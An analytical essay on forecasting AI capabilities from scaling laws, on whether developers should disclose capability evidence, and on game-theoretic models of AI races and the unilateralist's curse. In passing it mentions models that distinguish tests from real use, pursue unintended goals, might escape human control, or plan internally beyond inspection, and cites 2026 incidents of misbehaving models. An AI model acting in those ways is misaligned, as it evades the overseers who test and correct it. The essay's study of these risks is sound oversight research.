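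A fitted law for successive models would correct this error. If a company's new model needs 2 × 10^24 operations to reach a loss that took 10^25 a year earlier, training has become five times as efficient. Heim and Koessler call compute adjusted this way "effective compute" and consider it a better proxy for risk, but much harder to measure. They also point out that a threshold might need to rise, for example if models above it turn out to be harmless. A regulator needs evidence about capabilities as well as efficiency to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

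Safety researchers have a different problem because low scores contain very little information. If every public model solves between 0 and 2% of a set of hacking tasks, the next one might solve 3% or 40%. A developer can look for early signs by training a series of small models with the planned recipe, but outsiders usually can't. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most forecasting methods need either such a series or scores well above zero from many models, and neither is available for a single training run with a new design. A researcher who guesses wrong may spend a year testing a safeguard on models too weak to defeat it.

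### From loss to capability

A loss curve helps these people only if they can infer from it what a model will be able to do. The inference is good for models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that such models have the same capabilities if they have the same pretraining loss, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. But companies keep changing their data, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data has contributed more to recent progress than better model recipes. So the inference is least secure when the improvement comes from better data, which may be the kind that matters most.

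The choice of test text can also change the conclusion drawn from a loss curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) uses results from an earlier study to compare models trained on two public collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. RedPajama appeared to prepare models better for CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, when loss was measured on C4, but C4 appeared better when loss was measured on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. If a company publishes a loss curve without identifying the test text, outsiders cannot judge whether the choice of text makes the result look better.

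The same three researchers studied how performance on 46 tasks changed as loss fell. On 18 of them, or 39%, it improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28 it got worse, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. The 39% is specific to the models and tasks in the earlier study. The researchers also compared ten of the tasks across two studies and found different trends on three, in one case because one study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Still, all the tasks came from well-known benchmarks, and irregular results were easy to find.

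Loss can fall smoothly while an ability appears abruptly, partly because loss is an average over every token in the test text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer there from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by ln(90), or about 4.5. The average loss falls by only 0.00045, which is too small to notice on a chart and less than a hundredth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla on Wikipedia text.

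Tasks that need many correct steps add another reason. If an answer consists of 20 tokens and all must be right, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time produces a correct answer in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per token it succeeds in 12% of attempts, and at 98% in 67%. Over the same range the loss per token declines gradually from 0.22 to 0.11 and then 0.02. (The calculation treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't, but the general shape is right.)

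This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term for tasks on which models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method might create the apparent jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the probabilities models give to individual tokens follow a smooth curve.

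Later work found jumps that finer scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval, another exam benchmark, along with two continuous measures, the probability a model assigned to the right answer and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to the statistics behind the mirage argument. Under the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used, four successive models with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% would not count as emergent, though few people would call the rise from 20 to 90% smooth.

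Chance can also determine whether a capability seems to rise steadily or jump suddenly as models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many small models on addition, changing only the random seed, and testing them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. Someone who trains only one model at each size may therefore see either pattern. A frontier developer is in that position because it can't afford to train its largest model several times.

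Both sides of the dispute were partly right. Coarse scoring created some of the reported jumps, and evaluators can get earlier warning by recording the probability a model assigns to the right answer as well as pass or fail. Other jumps remain under finer scoring, and nobody has a general way to predict which tasks will have them. For oversight, the coarse score is often the one that matters, because an attempt to do something like break into a network either works or doesn't.

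### How well researchers can forecast abilities

Forecasts of benchmark scores have improved a good deal since 2025, mostly because researchers stopped relying on average loss alone. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went straight from compute to accuracy. Their team at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple law to each of twelve benchmarks:

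−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for the benchmark. Researchers fitted the law to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, though it reached 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Predicting accuracy directly extrapolated better than the usual method of predicting an intermediate quantity, such as loss, and converting it into accuracy, because the errors from those two steps add up.

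This is good evidence that a company can predict routine improvements on its own models, but weaker evidence that it can predict surprises. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed for these forecasts and left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. Their law can't be fitted to an ability the small models don't have.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on public models to predict how accuracy tends to develop. Its inputs are a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, which contain information that is lost in an average. Across 66 tasks its mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped formulas, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. An outsider could use such a tool on a company's model, but only with much more detailed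 data than a chart of average loss.

The most direct attack on the problem of near-zero scores is from November 2026. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made hard tests easier by degrees so that even weak models would get some answers right. In one version, they put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. In another, they gave the whole solution but hid a random share of its words. A third version let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as more compute. Above a minimum level, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in

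β₁ × log₁₀(C) + β₂ × H + β₃

where H is the amount of help. The researchers estimate the constants from small models with and without hints, then set H to zero and C to the compute of the large model.

Their main test used Delphi, a public series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute. They used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times more. The forecast made with hints was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's worst forecast, based on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, was nearly 100% for a larger model that scored 12%.

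For safety researchers, this may be the most useful result of the group, since it could reveal a dangerous ability before any affordable model shows it. Producing it requires worked solutions with clear reasoning, which will become harder to find as tests approach the limits of human knowledge. It also requires careful repetition. The average error on the Delphi series was 10.2 points with one random seed per budget and 3.3 with several. Of the five model families, only Delphi was trained as a scaling series on one data recipe. Van Adrichem and colleagues name the shortage of such series as the main limitation of their forecasting study.

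Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line, are even harder to forecast. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates because developers no longer disclose training compute for most frontier models. They first predicted each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict its score on agent tests. For January 2026, they forecast a score of 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, if developers made little effort to get the best out of their models, and 87% with strong effort.

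That gap comes entirely from what happens after pretraining. With the researchers' simple set of tools, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the bugs. With another group's more elaborate software, the same model solved 62.2%, though its pretraining loss was unchanged. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, Pimpale and colleagues expected a score equal to the expert baseline around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, a range of nearly eight years that is too wide to help a regulator much.

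*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper end of what models with a given amount of pretraining compute achieve after later training, whereas most forecasts give a single expected score. An upper estimate suits a regulator better, because a threshold should allow for the developer that gets the most out of its model.

An overseer can use a loss curve alone to detect that something has changed, often earlier than product releases would show it, but not to tell which tasks the next model will master. That requires task scores from a series of models, preferably with each model's compute and a description of how the company tested them.

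### The case for sharing evidence about capabilities

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped set up ARC Evals (now METR), argued in 2023 that sharing information about what models can do lowers the risk from AI even if it also attracts investment. He meant test results, the tests themselves, accounts of where models do well or badly, and small improvements to agents that evaluators couldn't easily leave out of a report. Scaling results weren't his main subject, but his argument about capabilities applies well to trends and task scores. He didn't defend publishing pretraining recipes.

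Christiano's main argument for sharing is that understanding models is valuable. A company that underestimates its models will spend too little on security and other precautions. Even a cautious company can make a serious mistake, for instance by assuming that its model can't tell a test from real use. He thinks governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. The people who push AI forward already have a good sense of what models can do, so published evidence mostly informs everyone else. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce risk by tens of percent, and guessed that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He acknowledged that these numbers had little basis.

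Estimates of what overseers lose don't have to be very accurate to justify publishing a trend, because a loss chart doesn't save rivals any compute. A training recipe helps overseers less and speeds rivals up more, so a guess about evaluation results isn't enough to decide whether to publish it.

Christiano also argued that speeding up some systems is tolerable. In 2023, language model agents worked through a task in written steps that people could follow, and he considered this one of the safer ways to build powerful AI. He also worried about an "overhang", in which companies neglected agents for years and then invested heavily, so that abilities could rise very quickly. Earlier progress would use up some of the easy improvements. He guessed that speeding up agents by one day would slow later progress by half a day, and that a day for safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI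 was powerful. On those estimates, the gain and the loss cancel out.

The replies mostly attacked this second support. One reader expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, so that more of the planning would happen inside the model, where nobody could inspect it. Christiano answered that models still improved mainly by copying people's step-by-step reasoning, and offered to bet that the advantage of written reasoning and tools over quick answers would grow. Developers have since moved some way towards what the reader feared, and reinforcement learning now teaches models much of their skill at coding and science. The overhang argument also doesn't transfer easily to pretraining, because Christiano expected early progress to give back more time in areas with little investment, and pretraining has had enormous investment for years.

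Another reader had doubts about speeding up agents but accepted the argument from understanding, and thought it was enough by itself to justify a lot of sharing. The same seems true of scaling evidence. This reader also wanted evaluators to be very careful with anything that might reveal how a company had built its model, and feared that companies would compete for the highest score on a published test of dangerous abilities. Publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model, would reduce that temptation, but it would also hide which company was pulling ahead, which a regulator might need to know.

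METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, later gave a reason why the timing of disclosure matters. It objected to safety policies that concentrate on testing just before release, because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. Thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it inside the company, and it might pursue goals that its developer didn't intend. Since stopping a release prevents none of this, METR wanted companies to forecast capabilities before training and avoid building models that their safeguards couldn't handle. It also asked them to publish their rules for deciding when to scale up and for disclosing dangerous abilities.

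Before training, there is no model to test, so a forecast has to come from scaling evidence. METR compared disclosing capabilities to the way security researchers handle a newly discovered software flaw, which they may not announce until it is safe to do so. It didn't ask companies to publish everything at once, and it conceded that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft. Its argument therefore supports early forecasts inside the company more strongly than early publication.

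After a series of incidents with misbehaving models in 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgments by companies or their assessors. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify. An expert's assurance, after reviewing the evidence, that the risk is acceptable is of limited use when experts don't yet agree on what to look for. Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can judge the risk themselves.

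Cotra expects outside scientists to strike a different balance between safety and speed, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from faster progress. Published evidence would also expose assessors who are careless or too friendly to the companies they assess. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange details in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents. Cotra would like those documents to contain enough detail for other companies to copy the methods, but details of training would spread the same way. Cotra accepts that assessors must redact some commercial information, and notes that METR left its prompts and code out of one of its investigations.

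### The reply that oversight evidence also helps rivals

Kokotajlo's 2025 post argues for openness in the most extreme case, the development of AI that matches the best human experts at every kind of mental work. He expected a company to keep such a system secret while using it to build stronger ones. A few dozen people would judge whether it was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide what to do. Kokotajlo had once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify competition. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would go nearly as fast as they could anyway, and that China would learn the secrets through espionage while the American public would not.

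Kokotajlo proposed that companies whose models pass certain benchmark scores should publish their best internal results on all capability measures of interest. They should also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, keep a public argument for why their work is safe, and let employees criticise it freely. He admitted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thought company leaders and officials would exaggerate this drawback, because the most capable foreign rival would already know those things.

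The strongest objection came from a commenter on Kokotajlo's post. Even if China steals everything, American companies and developers of open models probably don't spy on their rivals as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so secrecy still slows down many competitors. Internal test results, employees' comments and access to models would together show them which line of research works, and they could stop wasting effort on others. Executives could use a rival's results to win approval for a very large investment. A competitor with access to a model could also train its own on the answers (distillation). An outsider who only wants to know whether the system is dangerous receives much the same information as a competitor who wants to build one.

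The commenter added that disclosure might favour the wrong companies. Those that spend most on protecting their secrets may also spend most on safety, and a rule requiring everyone to publish would take more from them than from careless companies. Ideally, information would flow only from reckless developers to careful ones. The commenter also estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse because of concerns about publicity, law or jobs.

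Another participant replied that these were good reasons for a company not to publish on its own, but that a rule for all companies would change the situation. People in the industry and investors largely know what is happening already, while the public and politicians can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them. On this view, disclosure helps overseers more than rivals. The commenter thought the added considerations weren't very strong but agreed that transparency would probably raise spending on safety. The two didn't settle how large the speed-up would be.

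The objection is decisive against some disclosures but weak against others. Distillation needs access to a model, so it is no reason to withhold a curve, a formula or a table of scores. The point about research directions applies fully to recipes and data methods, as the Chinchilla ratio showed. A chart that confirms the existing trend should have little effect on investment by companies that already spend heavily. A chart that shows a sudden improvement could still move a lot of money, but overseers need to see that kind most.

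The objection is weakest against forecasts that a company registers before a large training run and later discloses with the results. OpenAI nearly did this with GPT-4. It forecast the final loss shortly after the run had started, and publishing the comparison revealed almost nothing about how to build the model. If a company expects its next model to solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks and the model solves 40%, a regulator who sees both figures learns that the company's safety planning relies on poor predictions. For similar reasons, the objection is also weak against disclosing scores on dangerous tasks by date, including those of models that the company uses only internally. The same is true of a trend in loss, if the test text stays the same and the company says what kind of text it is.

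It is harder to decide whether to publish the total gain in efficiency from one model to the next. The regulator in the threshold example needed this number, and publishing it wouldn't reveal the method behind the gain. But a rival who reads that a competitor now needs a fifth of the compute will start looking for the reason. A company could limit the damage by publishing a rounded figure after some months, though the warning would then come later.

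Even if recipes, data methods and the small training runs behind a fitted law are kept from the public, overseers need some of this material to decide whether to believe the rest. In their 2026 experiments with small models, Lourie and colleagues tried different numbers of training settings at each model size. With 4 settings per size no scaling law was visible, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. A published curve looks equally convincing whether or not the company tried enough settings, so someone has to inspect the runs under a duty of confidentiality, as METR did inside Anthropic in 2026 or as a government might under a reporting law.

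## Deciding whether openness makes a race safer, and who should decide

A published score or loss curve can change what rivals do even if they learn nothing from it about building AI models. A company that learns it is far ahead can spend longer on safety testing, while one that learns a competitor has caught up may cut its testing short. Researchers have studied simple mathematical models of a race, in which the reaction that prevails depends a good deal on how much luck affects who wins.

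### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

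A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. µ is the importance of capability relative to cutting corners. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so doing so rarely changes who wins when µ is 10.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

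If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each has half a chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, which adds ε × s × e/µ to the team's expected payoff. It also subtracts ε/2, because half the time the team would have won anyway and now has a less safe AI. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(2e), which is 1 here, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

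If each team knows only its own capability x, its equilibrium safety level is s = x/(1 + e), which is x/2 when e = 1. A team with a capability of 1.8 then chooses a safety level of 0.9, and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2, because a weak team has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. The stronger team still wins, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is one third.

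If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the other team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, so overtaking would be worth s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader chose a higher safety level, the other team would do better by overtaking. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2, however capable both teams are. The average risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

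Public information is worse in this example because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. As capability becomes more important, both risks fall, but the risk with private information falls much faster. With µ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public. However, public information can be safer when the teams are less hostile. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the same formulas give a risk of 56% with private information and 42% with public.

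### What luck changes

In that model the higher score always wins, so a tiny lead decides everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They keep two competitors and the same trade-off between safety and speed, but give the first competitor a chance of winning of

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

In this formula, e is the constant of about 2.718, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 2, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in the 2013 model.

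Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is completely safe at very low decisiveness, because cutting corners hardly improves anyone's chances of winning. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first more dangerous than public information, which becomes the worst case only when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the two are equally dangerous at about m = 6, but this threshold is specific to those settings. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information, but a company that tests its own models can hardly remain ignorant.

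An example with two developers shows how this works. Suppose both know the gap in capability, enmity is 1 and only the winner's safety matters. A developer's expected payoff is then s × P, its safety multiplied by its chance of winning. Cutting safety by ε raises P by ε × m × P × (1 − P), and the best choice is

s = 1 / (m × the rival's chance of winning)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When the developers are tied, the rival's chance is one half, so s = 2/m. (With other levels of enmity it is 2 divided by m times the enmity.) When they are not tied, the two choices have to be solved together, which gives the following chances of disaster:

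| Decisiveness | Known tie | Known gap of 0.5 | Known gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| m = 4 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| m = 10 | 80% | 58% | 18% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% | 0% |

When luck plays no part in the race, learning that it is tied is disastrous, and learning that the gap is wide makes everyone safe. As luck matters more, a known tie becomes much less dangerous. Safety improves more slowly with luck when capabilities are private, because most of the danger then comes from weak developers who suspect they are behind, and a small change in decisiveness barely alters their chances. Publishing capabilities helps by showing these developers that the race is either closer or more hopeless than they feared, though the table shows that a laggard with some chance of a lucky win still takes risks.

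The example assumes that capabilities are fixed, both developers know how decisive the race is, each chooses its safety level once, and a disaster is equally bad for both. It also assumes that the loser never deploys anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that last assumption by letting the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. The risk rises in all three information cases because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. This version is closer to the AI industry, where several companies deploy powerful models at the same time.

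### Evidence from real and experimental races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. They contrast it with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, whose public success showed the Americans they had a close competitor. The Americans then hurried to launch their own satellite within four months.

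These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. Sputnik went up on a version of the Soviet long-range missile, so the same rocket appears as a public demonstration in one case and a secret in the other. The missile case is still a useful warning for AI companies, because a boast that nobody can check may alarm competitors without showing them where they stand. A loss curve measured on an unnamed text could have a similar effect.

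A developer's safety choices may depend more on its rivals' behaviour than on their capability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous action, though a player's position in the race also mattered. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only suggestive. If they hold for companies, a developer that publishes its capabilities but nothing about its precautions leaves out the information competitors respond to most.

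### Which scaling results the models describe

In these models, information shows each competitor where the others stand and has no other effect. This assumption is reasonable for a trend in loss by date, a table of test scores or a company's position on a fitted scaling law. Even then, it overstates what rivals learn, because loss is only a rough guide to capability.

A training recipe or a method for filtering data is different because it makes whoever receives it more capable. Suppose the leader in the race without luck is 0.8 ahead and enmity is 1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it publishes a recipe that brings its rival within 0.3, its safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 70%. This loss of safety adds to the harm from the months of acceleration estimated earlier. Publishing may also lead more developers to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*,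 which presents a related model of competition between states, finds that when the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Publishing a fitted scaling law could reveal who is ahead and also make the race more decisive, an effect that neither race model includes. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with technology that builds on earlier versions and with a clear understanding of how investment turns into success, which a reliable scaling law provides. Their historical parallel is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily on speed.

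Nobody has measured how decisive AI development is. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in a plain-language summary that leading AI companies regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. They take this as a sign that progress is uncertain enough to discourage reckless racing. That reading was reasonable a few years ago, but companies have since become better at forecasting the results of large training runs, and the leading developers are close together. In the models, these conditions make public information more dangerous. Luck still plays a part, though, and a small lead in pretraining loss can vanish after reinforcement learning.

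Rivals also learn much of this information once a company releases a model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this by modeling a race in which competitors can observe each other's internal capabilities only after a delay. Publishing a loss curve shortens that delay, so it should affect the race less than a move from complete secrecy to complete openness does in the older race models.

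The models also omit two things that matter to a decision to publish. First, they compare worlds in which everyone's capability is public with worlds in which nobody's is, but a company that publishes alone informs its rivals and learns nothing in return. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future research. Second, the models include no regulators, forecasters or outside safety researchers. So if public information makes competitors more reckless, that harm has to be weighed against the early warning the same information gives everyone else.

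### Openness about capabilities and openness about methods

Nick Bostrom, one of the researchers behind the 2013 model, included these outsiders in a broader analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). It considers openness about science, code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Bostrom expects openness about science and code to speed up AI somewhat, but he worries more that it would narrow the gap between competitors, since those with the same algorithms would be separated only by computing power and data.

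A close race takes away the leader's option to pause. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that needs six more months to design and test controls after finishing the rest of its AI. It can do this work if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only a month, a less careful developer would overtake it. A narrow lead also rules out safety measures that make an AI slower or less capable. When more companies are near the front, at least one is more likely to go ahead without adequate controls, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

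This argument applies directly to recipes and data methods, which help the followers most. It is weaker for results that would have spread widely before AI became dangerous, and Bostrom thought in 2017 that this might be true of much of the research at the time. A company deciding in 2026 can't rely on this exception as easily, because the best recent models already find new weaknesses in cryptography and break into hardened test networks.

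Bostrom is more favourable to openness about capabilities. It would help governments and society prepare and would direct more safety work to where it is needed, and none of this requires technical details. He acknowledges the result from *Racing to the Precipice* in a note, so he doesn't regard such openness as harmless. He also mentions the option of disclosing capabilities only to selected audiences. Openness about goals and plans for sharing the benefits could also make a race safer by lowering enmity, because a company that expects to gain from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners.

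Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose judging research that someone could misuse by whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether an effective defence exists, how many people would work on one and how easily it would spread. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

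Software flaws usually pass the test, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it over the internet. A method published in 2003 for copying a building's master key did badly, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Knowledge of uranium enrichment would have failed in the 1960s, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that AI research is harder to defend against than software flaws. Many AI misuses exploit social habits that a software update can't fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

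Shevlane and Dafoe's test covers only deliberate misuse, so it needs some changes before it applies to scaling results. A scaling result helps people build models, and the harm may come from a developer with no bad intentions. In an appendix, they suggest replacing the attacker with someone who uses the technology negligently or puts other goals before safety. The defenders would then be regulators, safety researchers and the companies that must prepare for stronger models.

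With that change, the test separates recipes from trends quite well. A recipe resembles the centrifuge design. It mainly helps companies that have enough chips to use it but haven't found it themselves, and it gives overseers little they could use to build a safeguard. A trend is more like the size of a nuclear explosion, which Shevlane and Dafoe accept would help people prepare if they knew it. But a warning is useful only if somebody can act on it, and there is no equivalent of a software patch for an AI model that is much more capable than expected. If regulators had neither the power nor a plan to respond, publishing the trend would offer little protection.

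Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" How soon rivals would rediscover a recipe still affects how much publishing it speeds them up. But if every company publishes because it expects the others to, together they cause an acceleration none of them would have chosen.

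### When any one holder can publish

Several people or companies often know the same result, and any of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too many releases even if everybody means well. Each holder estimates, with some error, whether publication would do more good than harm. If those who think it harmful withhold the result, its release depends on the holder with the most optimistic estimate.

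Let V be the true value of publication, and suppose that each holder's error is independent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one of N holders publishes is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(−V) is the chance that a single holder estimates the value to be negative. If publication is harmful, with V = −1, a lone holder publishes by mistake 16% of the time. With four holders the chance is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in this example is selfish or biased.

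Ten people wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, and hundreds may know a result that several companies have found independently. They seldom know how many others have it. Their errors are not fully independent, because colleagues read the same evidence and talk to one another, so the true chances are lower than the formula gives. The curse also doesn't describe a company that publishes to attract staff or investors, which has a conflict of interest that better estimates of the common good wouldn't remove.

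Bostrom and colleagues offer three kinds of remedy. Holders can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, although discussing a dangerous result may spread it. They can each demand a higher estimate before acting, as a careful bidder offers less than an item seems worth. If both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each holder should publish only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54 when there are two holders, or above about 1 when there are four. Finally, they can defer to the group by following existing rules, holding a majority vote or acting as they think a majority would wish.

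Biologists managed something like this in 1974, when American researchers agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had discussed the dangers. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines. The researchers could identify one another and had strong reasons to protect their reputations among colleagues. Competing AI companies have a harder task, particularly across borders.

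A vote also requires deciding who can take part. Including only those able to publish is simple, but it leaves out people who chose not to develop that ability because they thought it dangerous, as well as everyone else the decision affects. For a scaling result, the people able to publish are mostly employees of companies that profit from faster AI progress.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, defends independent action against the theory. It argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress and that society already punishes dissent heavily. Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. An employee who finds that their company is hiding a dangerous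 jump in capability could be in the same position, which is a reason to count outsiders' interests too.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that extra caution against the curse is most worthwhile for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI would be all three. In many areas, society already catches individual mistakes. A chemist can safely send a doubtful drug candidate on for testing, for example, because years of trials will follow.

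### A vote on measuring capabilities

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to guard against the curse by holding a vote. She wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do. She expected this to bring powerful AI somewhat sooner but thought the benefits outweighed that harm. Before inviting applications, she asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing extreme risks from AI whether the programme would do more good than harm.

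Thirty people replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. The first reactions were less clear, with 16 people in favour and 11 torn. One respondent worried that tests would create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous results. Another favoured small experiments but would have objected to a $5 million run that trained a leading model on many game environments. This person distinguished measuring capabilities from creating them, which is much like the distinction between a trend and a recipe.

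The survey is good evidence that many of Cotra's colleagues shared her optimism. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of 47 would still have been a narrow majority. A bigger problem is that Cotra picked those 47 herself, and all of them worked in one small field, though she tried to include different schools of thought. They answered under their own names to someone with influence over the field's funding, who began her email by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. One reader of the results argued that an independent party should have run the survey. Most respondents said they had well-developed views of their own, but people in a small field can make the same mistakes. The survey was also about grants for measurement, so it doesn't show that these people would have approved of publishing a company's loss curve, let alone its training methods.

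Asking more people can lead to the opposite error if each has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. Suppose publishing a warning about a jump in capability would be beneficial, with V = 1, and five managers must all approve it. With the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one manager blocks it. Requiring everyone to agree protects against reckless releases by letting the most pessimistic person decide.

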